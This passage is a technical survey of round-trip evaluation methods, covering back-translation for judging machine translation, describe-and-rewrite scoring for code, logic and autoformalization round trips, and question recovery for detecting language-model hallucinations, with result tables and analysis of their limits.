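They tested this on translations from a 2019 contest, covering seven languages into English and eight out of it, with 11 to 22 competing systems for each pair. They used Google Translate for every backward translation, which removes one weakness of Somers's design, where a site that was good at reversing its own mistakes could earn a high score. The table gives the scores' average correlations with human ratings of the translations, for whole systems (Pearson) and for single sentences (a version of Kendall's coefficient). The last row shows ordinary BLEU, which needs a reference translation.

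| Measure | Systems, into English | Systems, out of English | Sentences, into English | Sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip with BLEU | 0.596 | 0.221 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Round trip with chrF | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Round trip with BERTScore | 0.790 | 0.654 | 0.118 | 0.268 |
| BLEU with a reference | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.223 | 0.368 |

Round-trip translation scored with BERTScore ranked systems fairly well. Its average system-level correlation was 0.578, compared with 0.439 for YiSi-2, the only other metric in the contest that worked without references and covered every language pair. For English to German, the correlation was 0.951, slightly higher than for BLEU with a reference. But results varied widely between languages. The correlation was 0.966 for English to Kazakh and only 0.071 for English to Chinese.

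For single sentences, every measure in the table did much worse. The two kinds of coefficient are not directly comparable, but most of the gap is what one would expect from averaging. Suppose the score of each sentence is the system's true quality plus random noise. If the true quality of the systems has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each system translates $n$ sentences, then the correlation between average score and true quality is

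$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)}}.$$

On a 100-point scale with $\tau = 2$ and $\sigma = 20$, one sentence gives a correlation of 0.10, while the 1,997 sentences of the English–German test give 0.98. So a score that is almost useless on one sentence can rank systems very well over a whole test set.

The formula also shows that this fails when the systems are all about equally good, because $\tau$ is then small and the noise matters again. Moon and colleagues found that the correlations generally drifted toward zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the best few systems. The round trip was most reliable for language pairs where the systems differed widely, which is where an evaluator needs it least.

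Averaging removes only random errors. A site that falls back on word-for-word translation makes the same kind of error in every text, so its score stays too high however many sentences it translates. Somers's scores were unreliable even though each also covered about 100 sentences.

The choice of backward system mattered less with BERTScore, which tolerates paraphrase, than with BLEU. Moon and colleagues repeated the English–German test with eight backward systems. With BERTScore, the correlation was between 0.934 and 0.956 for the six strongest systems and fell to 0.789 for the weakest, a model they had stopped training early. With BLEU, it ranged from 0.509 to 0.845. The best translator was not the best backward system. Google's translations scored higher on BLEU than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's system gave slightly higher correlations. Moon and colleagues suggest that some backward systems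 repair the output under test, for example by turning "Kim" back into "Kim Jong Un".

Crone and colleagues ran a similar test on individual sentences and got a worse result. They took 7,000 English sentences with German translations that professionals had rated, used Google Translate to turn the German back into English, and scored how similar the two English versions were. The correlation between these scores and the ratings was 0.05 for BLEU, 0.07 for their baseline embedding model, and 0.10 for another embedding model.

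They then read some of the failures. In some cases the translator had copied the English sentence, usually a list of names or titles, so the round trip was flawless. Raters disagreed widely about these, since it isn't clear whether a German text should translate a title such as "The Wind that Shakes the Barley". In another case the human score looked wrong. A sentence about religious beliefs before 1890 came back as "Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", and the raters had given the equally meaningless German version 87 out of 100. Problems with the ratings therefore explain some of the missing correlation.

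### Copied words

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, offer another explanation for the early failures. Statistical translation systems, the main kind before neural networks, often copied unknown words straight into the translation. In the paper's example, a bad system leaves the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech" untranslated, so both come back intact. A better system translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which comes back as "Biotechnology" and lowers the score because it doesn't match the original.

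To test this, they built statistical translation systems for six language pairs and ran each in two versions, one that copied unknown words and one that dropped them. They then compared forward BLEU with round-trip BLEU.

| Language pair | Kendall's coefficient with copying | Kendall's coefficient without copying |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −0.40 | 0.60 |
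| Czech to English | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.40 | 1.00 |

Pearson's correlation changed even more, from between −0.90 and −1.00 to between 0.99 and 1.00. This is good evidence that copying *can* reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that it caused the early failures. The systems for each pair differed mainly in how many phrases they could translate, and those that could translate the fewest had the most unknown words to copy, so the design made the effect of copying about as large as it could be.

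Moon and colleagues' results also suggest that copying isn't the whole explanation. The team compared the 2019 neural systems with systems from a 2012 contest, which were statistical or based on hand-written rules. If copying were the main problem, round-trip BLEU should have agreed less well with human ratings for the older systems than for the neural ones. It did for English to German (0.52, against 0.80 for the neural systems), but not for English to Czech (0.26 against −0.63) or German to English (0.53 against 0.13). Paraphrase may be the bigger problem for neural systems, which reword more freely.

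Neural translation systems copy fewer words from the source than statistical ones do. Zhuo and colleagues compared one of each, translating between German and English. In the two directions, 17% and 21% of the words in the statistical system's output were copies, compared with 9% and 10% for the neural system. Most of the neural system's copies were names that are the same in both languages.

They next tested neural systems on 380 language pairs, this time asking whether pairs with good round trips also had good forward translations. For mBART50, a model covering 50 languages, the correlation between round-trip and forward scores was 0.78 using BLEU, 0.63 using chrF and 0.53 using BERTScore. BERTScore gave the lowest correlation although it had done best for Moon and colleagues, perhaps because the model behind it was trained mainly on English and most of the texts were in other languages.

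The correlations rose to 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88 when the round trip started in the target language. To grade a system that translates English into Kazakh, for example, you translate a Kazakh text into English and back, then compare the two Kazakh texts. The last step is the translation being graded, so the comparison directly tests the system's Kazakh. This method can grade a system, but it can't grade a translation of a particular English letter, because the letter isn't used in the test.

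These high figures are also easier to reach than they look. The standard was an automatic score, not human judgment, and mBART50 translates some languages far better than others, so even a crude measure can separate the good language pairs from the bad. Ranking competing systems is harder. On news articles in ten language pairs, with five systems each, Kendall's coefficient averaged 0.48 for round trips starting in the source language and 0.70 for those starting in the target language, so round-trip scores ranked about 74% and 85% of the pairs of systems correctly.

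For individual sentences, Zhuo and colleagues compared round-trip scores with human ratings of about 148,000 translations. A combination of several round-trip measures had a Kendall's coefficient of 0.16 for Chinese to English and 0.26 for English to German. COMET-QE, a model trained to predict human ratings from the source and the translation, reached 0.33 and 0.43. Adding the round-trip scores to it raised these to 0.34 and 0.44. Round-trip scores therefore add a little information, but COMET-QE is the better starting point for anyone who can run it for the language in question.

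Zhuo and colleagues also suggest a defense against systems that score well by copying. They run each system's translations through every competitor's backward step as well as its own, and average the scores. When they added two statistical systems that copy to a group of five neural ones, the ordinary round trip's ranking of the seven had almost no correlation with the true ranking (a Kendall's coefficient of −0.05), while the cross-check's ranking reached 0.62. Without the copying systems, the cross-check did slightly worse than the ordinary round trip (0.42, compared with 0.48).

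### Eight chains of languages

Current language models translate far better than any system in those studies, which makes ordinary round trips too easy for them, so Skorobogat and colleagues made the trip longer. Their benchmark, *Lost in Translation*, takes 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages and back into English. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The texts are paragraphs from academic abstracts, slangy messages, and passages whose meaning depends on politeness, implication or context. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares each result with the original using the MQM error scheme. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed, grouped by how much training text is available for the languages in the chain.

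| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

All four models do much worse on the low-resource chains, and Qwen3 fails almost completely. This is partly because each chain contains five translations, so small losses add up. If a text had a 90% chance of surviving each step, it would have a 59% chance of surviving all five, which matches Gemini's result. A chain's result also doesn't show which language caused the errors. Qwen3 doesn't officially support Quechua or Amharic, and one unsupported language is enough to ruin every later translation in the chain. Models released since may do considerably better.

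The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. This figure comes from single trips from English into seven widely used languages and back, not from the chains. It covers only three models, each counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

With six items, a Spearman coefficient of 0.94 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swap between neighbors. Of the 720 possible orders, one matches perfectly and five differ by such a swap, so a random order would agree at least this well 0.8% of the time. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but we can't tell from six related models how strong it would be among others. Skorobogat and colleagues present the figure as a contrast with two popular multilingual benchmarks, whose correlations with the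 same ratings were −0.09 and −0.26. LMArena's users ask for many things besides translation, so their votes suggest that models with good round trips give answers that people like in those languages, but don't show that the translations were right.

### Idioms that come back intact

Skorobogat and colleagues also address Somers's objection with 60 sentences chosen to be hard to translate there and back, containing idioms, words with several meanings, misleading grammar, sudden changes of register, and physical words for abstract ideas. The models translated them through the same eight chains. On average, 41% passed, compared with 53% in the main benchmark, and idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35%. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in the main benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the category of text. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that instruction-following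 models largely overcome the classical criticisms.

The results show that difficult sentences don't change the ranking of models, but not that the intermediate translations were good whenever the final English was. Both rankings come from round-trip scores, so they would still agree if translating back into English hid errors in the same way in both sets of texts. To confirm that good final English reflects good intermediate translations, someone who reads the intermediate languages would have to rate those translations, and the ratings would have to agree with the round-trip scores.

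The paper's other argument rests on manual inspection. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness instead of correcting it, because they had been told to translate faithfully. This helps when the awkwardness reaches the final English, where the judge can see it, but it can also hide mistranslated idioms. If a model translates "tit for tat" word for word, a literal translation back into English restores the idiom. The better the model follows the instruction, the more likely the meaningless translation is to pass. Such a failure is less likely in a long chain, where the literal version has to survive several languages, than in a single round trip.

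*M-GATE*, a benchmark from August 2026, uses single round trips to translate 100 short English passages into 29 languages and back. Three small language models score how much meaning survives on a scale from 1 to 5. On 300 round trips, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists. But the linguists, like the models, compared only the original English with the returned English. Their agreement shows that the models can judge that comparison, not that the scores reflect the quality of the intermediate translation. *M-GATE* acknowledges that errors in the two directions may cancel out.

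Its designers left out deliberate ambiguity, puns and sentences with misleading grammar, some of which Skorobogat and colleagues had included. A translator usually has to choose one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, so the other is lost and the round trip can fail even if the translation is excellent. Every model gets a low score on such sentences, so the scores don't show which model is better.

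While looking for harder material, the designers tried 133 new passages. Numbers, dates, idioms and counterfactuals mostly came back intact, though older studies had listed many of these as weak points. Models most consistently lost information about who had done what. In passages about two people of the same sex, "she dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". This is a real loss, and a reader can see it from the English alone.

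Bad grammar is harder to detect. In a separate task, *M-GATE* tests whether models can tell if sentences are correct, and models that translate competently often do little better than chance. The sentences were chosen because they had fooled other models, so this exaggerates the weakness. The Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, which Finnish readers would notice at once, but three of five models accepted it. In a round trip, a model that misses the error would probably translate the sentence back as "We were supposed to go to Thailand" and get full marks.

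### What a failed trip is worth

A round trip is a reasonable way to compare translation systems that differ clearly in quality, if it covers many texts and uses a measure that accepts paraphrase. It can't reliably certify a single translation, because the back-translation may match the source perfectly even when the translation contains an idiom translated literally, a word copied from the source or a grammatical mistake.

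A failed round trip is more informative than a successful one, and it is stronger evidence against a translation than against a summary, because a translation is supposed to keep everything. If a price or a negation is missing from the reconstruction, either the forward or the backward step lost it, or the target language doesn't express it, which is rare for facts of that kind.

A failed round trip is far from proof that the translation is wrong. In the study that used round trips to pick out Pali translations for review, the translations with the worst scores were more than three times as likely as the average one to contain a major error, but most of them had no major error. When a round trip fails and the user can't read the translation, it makes sense to run the backward step again with a different system. If the same fact is missing both times, the error is more likely to be in the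 translation than in the backward step, and it is worth finding someone who can read the translation.

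## Describing code and writing it again

A round trip through a translation ends with a judgment about whether two English texts mean the same thing. Code allows a firmer comparison, because an evaluator can run the original program and the reconstruction on the same inputs and compare the results. The two programs can use different variable names or methods as long as the results match. Many projects come with *unit tests*, short programs that call a function with particular inputs and check what it returns, so the evaluator often doesn't need to write new tests.

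Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, because a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs. No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced 212 human-written changes to open-source projects with language models' versions. Manual inspection showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code, and some of the models' changes fixed a bug in only a few of the places where it occurred. Tests that a model writes for itself are weaker still. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' accuracy on their own tests was up to 40% higher than on the official ones, largely because their tests left out unusual cases.

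### Hiding a few lines

Allamanis and colleagues defined a score called *round-trip correctness*. For code, the evaluator first picks a region of 32 to 384 characters in a program. In the forward step, a model reads the region and some of the code around it, and describes the region in at most 128 characters. The evaluator then replaces the region with the description, written as a "TODO" comment, which programmers use to mark unfinished work. In the backward step, the same model writes the missing code from this comment. The similarity is 1 if the program then passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any.

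The length limit keeps wordy models from gaining an advantage and mostly rules out copying, though a very short region would still fit.

With $N_f$ descriptions of each region and $N_b$ reconstructions from each description, the estimated score is

$$R(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat{x}_{ij}).$$

Allamanis and colleagues used $N_f = 3$ and $N_b = 1$, so one region can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They sampled the descriptions at a fairly high temperature to make them differ, and the code at a low temperature.

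One example comes from a Python library. A function goes through a list and returns only the items it hasn't seen recently. The hidden lines handle the case where the function's window of recent items is full. They lower the count of the oldest item, and delete the count if no copies are left. Google's Gemini Pro described these lines three times. The first description explained the counting but left out that the window must be full, the second included this condition, and the third was wrong. Only the code written from the second description passed the tests, so the score for these lines was 1/3.

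Because the surrounding code can make the missing lines obvious, Allamanis and colleagues also measured a blind baseline, with an uninformative comment $\epsilon$, "TODO: Implement.", in place of the description. The lift is then

$$L(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim B(\epsilon)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat{x})\big].$$

A lift near zero can mean that the descriptions were useless or that the code was easy to guess. A negative lift suggests that the descriptions led the model to write worse code.

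### Seven models in 2024

Allamanis and colleagues tested whether the score measures anything useful by comparing it with *pass@1*, the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves on its first attempt. They used HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks. For the round trip, they removed the benchmark's description of each problem and had the model describe the correct solution instead. The table gives the HumanEval results. Its last column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

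| Model | Pass@1 | Round-trip score | Lift | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2% | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4% | 9.8% |

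The Pearson correlation between pass@1 and the round-trip score was 0.96 on both benchmarks. The paper also reports Spearman coefficients of 0.90 and 0.81, but these are the Kendall coefficients for the published scores. The Spearman coefficients would be 0.96 and 0.93. On HumanEval, the two scores rank only one pair of models differently, PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2.

The round-trip scores are much lower than pass@1, partly because HumanEval's descriptions include examples of inputs and outputs, which the models did not have to include in theirs. The forward step also introduces mistakes.

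Models with similar round-trip scores can differ in lift. PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 scored about the same, but PaLM's descriptions added 9.8 points and Nano's only 3.7, because Nano was better at guessing the code without a description. Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro scored the same without descriptions, so Pro's 16-point advantage came entirely from writing better descriptions or making better use of them.

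These results are good evidence that the score can rank models of clearly different ability. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and the score still ordered them correctly. But seven models with pass@1 scores from 20% to 76% are fairly easy to rank, and, as with translation, a score that ranks systems well can be unreliable for a single output. The correlation doesn't show that a particular description is right when its code passes the tests. It also doesn't directly validate the descriptions in general, because pass@1 measures how well a model writes code, not how well it explains code.

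The method's main attraction is that it also works where no benchmark exists. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 open-source Python projects and kept the 58 that yielded enough usable regions, 5,961 in all. They discarded about 40% of the candidate regions because the tests gave the same results with the region deleted, so even an empty reconstruction would have passed. Scores varied widely between projects. Both Gemini models did well on a collection of textbook algorithms, while the lowest scores were on jedi, a tool that analyzes Python code. The average lift was 7.0% for Nano and 21.5% for Pro. HumanEval is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a given project, but nobody had an independent measure of performance on these projects to compare with the round-trip scores.

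The same method works for edits. The model receives code from before and after a change, describes the change, and then must reproduce it from the old code and the description. Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of 1,000 edits exactly, and Gemini Nano 2 reproduced 5.2%. Their BLEU scores were close (73.7% and 72.3%) because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so a model that changes nothing still scores high.

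One of these edits replaced the name "localhost" with the address 127.0.0.1. Gemini Pro described the change correctly all three times, and each description led to the right code. But the descriptions had an average BLEU score of less than 2 out of 100, because the reference was a reviewer's comment about something else.

### What one passing description is worth

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) checked individual descriptions against human judgment. In its method, *IdentityChain*, a model writes a program from an English specification, describes that program, and writes a second program from its own description. The two programs should behave alike even if the first one doesn't do what the specification asked. After the first step, the evaluator renames every function "func", since a name such as "has close elements" would reveal what the program is for.

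The similarity measure is the share of tests on which both programs give the same output, or the same error message if they crash. This is more informative than checking whether both pass or both fail, because two programs can fail a test for different reasons.

People then judged whether GPT-3.5's descriptions of 163 programs were correct. The test-output score had a correlation of 0.46 with their judgments, compared with 0.29 for pass/fail agreement. For the 117 programs that were themselves correct, Min and colleagues could also compare each description with the original specification, using BERTScore and BLEU. The round-trip score had the highest correlation with the judgments, at 0.50, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore and 0.29 for BLEU, although those two measures used a reference. But a correlation of 0.50 explains only a quarter of the variance, so it supports trusting one description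 much less than 0.96 supports ranking seven models.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. On HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, GPT-4 wrote a correct first program for 74.8% of the specifications, but its second program matched its first for 84.0%. The two programs therefore matched in at least 15 cases where the first was wrong. GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate (71.8%) but matched its own first program only 56.4% of the time. GPT-4's match rate fell from 84.0% to 76.1% over five round trips.

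Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is a different quality from accuracy, whereas Allamanis and colleagues stress that their score tracks accuracy. Their results differ less than their conclusions. Across the 13 models that Min and colleagues tested on HumanEvalPlus, the correlation between accuracy and consistency after one trip is about 0.94. Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency, but a large difference in one usually comes with a large difference in the other.

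The failures often had the same cause as in the Python library example. Models described the conditions a program states explicitly but left out what it does when those conditions aren't met. They also wrote correct descriptions with incorrect examples of the program's output.

### Working an algorithm in both directions

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) removes English from the round trip. Its test uses four compression algorithms that restore the original text exactly. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into three a's and one b. A model receives an algorithm's code and an input, and must work out the output without running any code. Sometimes it receives the program for the opposite direction and must work out how to reverse it. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected output exactly.

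They tested 15 models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on 250 inputs per algorithm. The table shows how often the best of them, QwQ-32B, got the right answer at least once in five attempts.

| Algorithm | Compress, given the compressor | Compress, given the decompressor | Decompress, given the decompressor | Decompress, given the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 61.2% |
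| LZW | 18.0% | 18.7% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Huffman | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 11.1% |

Huffman compression requires counting the symbols, building a tree from the counts and writing out codes of different lengths. None of the 15 models got any input right when given the compressor. Only one model got any right when given the decompressor, and it got one out of 250. Decompressing is easier because the model receives the finished codes.

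QwQ-32B did at least as well when it was given the wrong program and had to reverse it. Maveli and colleagues attribute part of this to some decompressors being easier to reverse than the compressors are to follow. The model may also have learned these famous algorithms in training and relied little on the code it was given. Scoring may explain part of the large gap for arithmetic coding, where the compressed text is mainly a number between 0 and 1. The scoring accepted compressed answers within 0.001 but required every character of a decompressed text to be correct.

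Neither of two remedies closed the gap. When models criticized and revised their own answers, the first round helped and the second added little. Fine-tuning QwQ-32B on fewer than 100 worked examples per algorithm raised its score for arithmetic compression to 78.6%, but decompression reached only 30.8% and Huffman compression stayed at 0%. Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models can't keep track of an algorithm's changing state and reverse it. That conclusion is too broad, because the largest model they tested had 33 billion parameters and the leading models of January 2026 were far stronger.

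Exact reversibility also helps check programs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) has a model solve a problem and its inverse, then tests whether the two programs fit together. Because the inverse usually needs a different algorithm, the programs are unlikely to share a mistake. The test is reliable only if a match requires both programs to implement the same relation between inputs and outputs; looser tests did not give high reliability.

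### Logic into words and back

For formal logic, a theorem prover can check whether the rebuilt formula is equivalent to the original. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, used this check on randomly generated formulas. They had a model describe each formula in English, then had the same model turn the description back into a formula in a fresh context. For example, "it is raining today, and it was sunny yesterday, and it is raining today" may come back without the repetition and still pass, because the two formulas are equivalent. For first-order logic, which can make statements about "all" or "some" objects, no procedure can decide equivalence in every case, but the prover timed out on only 0.66% of the results.

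The test covered 17 models and about 85,000 expressions, including regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. When logical formulas had more than 20 operators such as "and" and "not", no model got more than half of them right, except in one set of formulas with a very simple structure. The models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the method can produce harder formulas as models improve. Its scores also correlated at 0.7 or higher with those from several existing benchmarks for logic and code.

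A false pass requires a wrong description and a second mistake that happens to restore the original formula. Karia and colleagues give its probability as

$$(1-p_I)(1-p_A)\,p_H,$$

where $p_I$ is the chance of a correct description, $p_A$ the chance of turning a description into the right formula, and $p_H$ the chance that a wrong description leads back to the original. If these are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, only 0.4% of trips are false passes.

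The calculation is reassuring only if $p_H$ is small, and $p_H$ can be large when a model makes the same mistake in both directions. By convention, "A or B and C" means "A, or both B and C". Suppose a model reads it as "A or B, and also C". Its description will be wrong, but the same misreading can produce the original formula when the model turns the description back into symbols. Karia and colleagues report that models often got operator precedence wrong.

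### Theorems and specifications

In formalized mathematics, the round trip usually starts from English. A model translates a theorem into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. Programmers do something similar when they write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do, and have a computer prove that the program meets it. The computer can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

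To check the meaning of a formal statement, an evaluator can have a model translate it back into English without seeing the original, and then compare the two English texts, which is again a matter of judgment. The scoring guidelines in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) make the comparison stricter by testing whether each text implies the other. A back-translation that implies the original but is not implied by it gets 2 points out of 3, because the formal theorem is stronger than necessary, which is acceptable.

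Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a third translation so that a computer can make the comparison. They translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two formal versions were equivalent. But this tests the second and third translations more than the first. If a rule requires "at least 100 feet" and the first formal version requires "more than 100 feet", perfect later translations will preserve the error and the solver will find the two formal versions equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can agree on the wrong meaning. Still, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift between the law and its back-translation, as measured by an entailment model.

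*ITPEval* (2026) applies the same three-step round trip to theorems, but checks only whether the formal versions are valid code. Even so, only about 11% of the Lean versions passed at either formal step.

### How often wrong statements get through

The best measurement of blind back-translation comes from Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*. They assembled 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements in four languages. To make the wrong pairs, they and earlier researchers negated theorems, changed numbers or altered the specified behavior of a program. They also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't succeed by noticing edits. One wrong pair matches a requirement to remove the first element of a list with a specification that removes the last. The back-translation clearly describes removing the last element, and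 the judge rejects the pair.

The table compares this method with a single model that sees the requirement and the formal statement together. Both judges had the same list of harmless rewrites and kinds of error. The figures are calculated from the published accuracy on correct and incorrect pairs.

| Language | Wrong statements accepted: direct | Wrong statements accepted: blind | Correct statements rejected: direct | Correct statements rejected: blind |
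|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 4.1% | 11.6% | 29.5% | 12.6% |
| Rocq | 0.5% | 1.8% | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Dafny | 7.7% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 8.3% |

Blind back-translation is more accurate on average than the direct judge in every language, including the fourth, Isabelle. But most of the gain comes from rejecting fewer correct statements, and in Lean it accepts almost three times as many wrong ones, so someone who mainly wants to keep errors out of a library of theorems might prefer the direct judge. Letting the translating model see the requirement made results worse by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which supports keeping it blind. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the advantage over the direct judge disappeared with the strongest judge model.

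The share of *accepted* statements that are wrong also depends on how many were wrong to begin with. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of an agent's statements were valid Lean code, but only 57.7% were also faithful, so about a third of the valid ones were wrong. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, at postgraduate and research level. The strongest system produced valid Lean for 61.8% of them, but only 11.2% passed a test of whether the statement and the intended theorem imply each other, so about four fifths of the valid ones failed. If the blind check had the same error rates on these valid statements as in the table, about 6% of those it accepted would be wrong for *Beyond Compilation* and about 37% for *SHADOWBENCH*. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than deliberate edits.

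*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested a combination of back-translation, a direct judge, numerical tests and a search for empty theorems. On three sets of statements, 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% of those the combination accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% for GPT-5.5 as a direct judge. The combination also flagged 45.1%, 38.4% and 14.7% of the correct statements. These results don't show how much the back-translation contributed.

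In one of their cases, back-translation missed an error. A theorem about the zeros of a function assumed a list of them in order of increasing real part, whereas the source orders them by absolute value. No list can meet all the theorem's assumptions, so any conclusion follows from them. The judge found the back-translation faithful, and the proof compiled. Mei and Douglas caught the error with a program that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. In another case, the original English theorem was false and its Lean version reproduced it faithfully, so back-translation correctly passed it. Only the numerical test found a counterexample.

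## Recovering the question from the answer

Some researchers use the same loop to look for *hallucinations*, false statements that a model makes up, although an answer is not another version of its question, as a translation is of its source. The source is the user's question, and the output under test is the model's answer. The backward step is to guess the question from the answer, and a guess far from the real question counts as a sign of error. For example, if a model names the wrong actors for a film, the question guessed from its answer may be about a different film.

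### Turning the examples around

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few-shot prompt, a list of example questions and answers that ends with the new question. After the model answers, a program reverses each example so that the answer comes before the question, then adds the new answer at the end. A model continues the pattern by writing a question. The examples show it what kind of question to write and how to word it, so differences in phrasing lower the score of a correct guess only slightly.

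The model makes five guesses, at temperatures rising from 0.6 to 0.92. The program then compares their embeddings with that of the real question $q$, and flags the answer if the average similarity is too low:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(\mathbf{q},\hat{\mathbf{q}}_k) < 0.91.$$

Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from another dataset. They tested the method on questions about the casts of 3,000 films, who wrote 3,000 books and when they were published, and the capitals of 181 countries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2, which made far more mistakes than current models would. GPT-3 got 37% of the casts wrong, and the smaller Llama-2 got 87% wrong. A cast counted as correct only if the names shared by the answer and the true cast made up at least 80% of all the names on the two lists combined. An answer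 that correctly named seven actors from a cast of ten, and no one else, would therefore count as a hallucination, although the model had invented nothing.

The table shows how well several methods separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, generates several more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the first. The last column gives the results of comparing the question's embedding directly with the answer's.

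| Answers | Same model guesses the question | All three models guess | SelfCheckGPT | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama-2 13B, books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |

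A model checking its own answers beat SelfCheckGPT in five of the six rows, but by at most 0.035. The comparison slightly favors SelfCheckGPT for the Llama-2 answers, because GPT-3 judged whether the new answers agreed. When GPT-3 also guessed the questions for the smaller Llama-2's book answers, the score rose to 0.828, compared with SelfCheckGPT's 0.784. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that a model often repeated its mistake when it answered the same question again, which SelfCheckGPT then counted as confirmation. Guessing the question is a different task, on which the model may not make the same mistake.

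For films, the direct comparison already detected wrong answers fairly well without any backward step. It did even better for capitals, scoring at least 0.95 on Llama-2's answers. Most of the wrong answers about capitals were probably easy to spot.

### What the answer has to contain

A cast list suits this method because few films share several actors. With many other answers, the question is much harder to recover. "Yes" could answer many questions, and "42" could be the product of 6 and 7 or somebody's age. The answer's wording also matters, as these made-up answers to "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?" show.

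| Answer | Correct? | Film in the likely guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robin Williams, Kirsten Dunst and Bonnie Hunt" | yes | Jumanji | pass |
| "Robin Williams" | yes, but incomplete | another of his films | false fail |
| "Tom Hanks and Tim Allen" | no | Toy Story | error caught |
| "Jumanji starred Tom Hanks and Tim Allen" | no | Jumanji | false pass |

The last two answers contain the same false claim, but the second names the film, so the backward model can copy the title into the question even if it has no information about the cast. Chatbot answers often restate the question, so this is a serious weakness outside a controlled test. In Yehuda and colleagues' film example, the answer lists the actors without repeating the title. Removing the restated question before the backward step would help, but a long answer may still contain other clues to the question.

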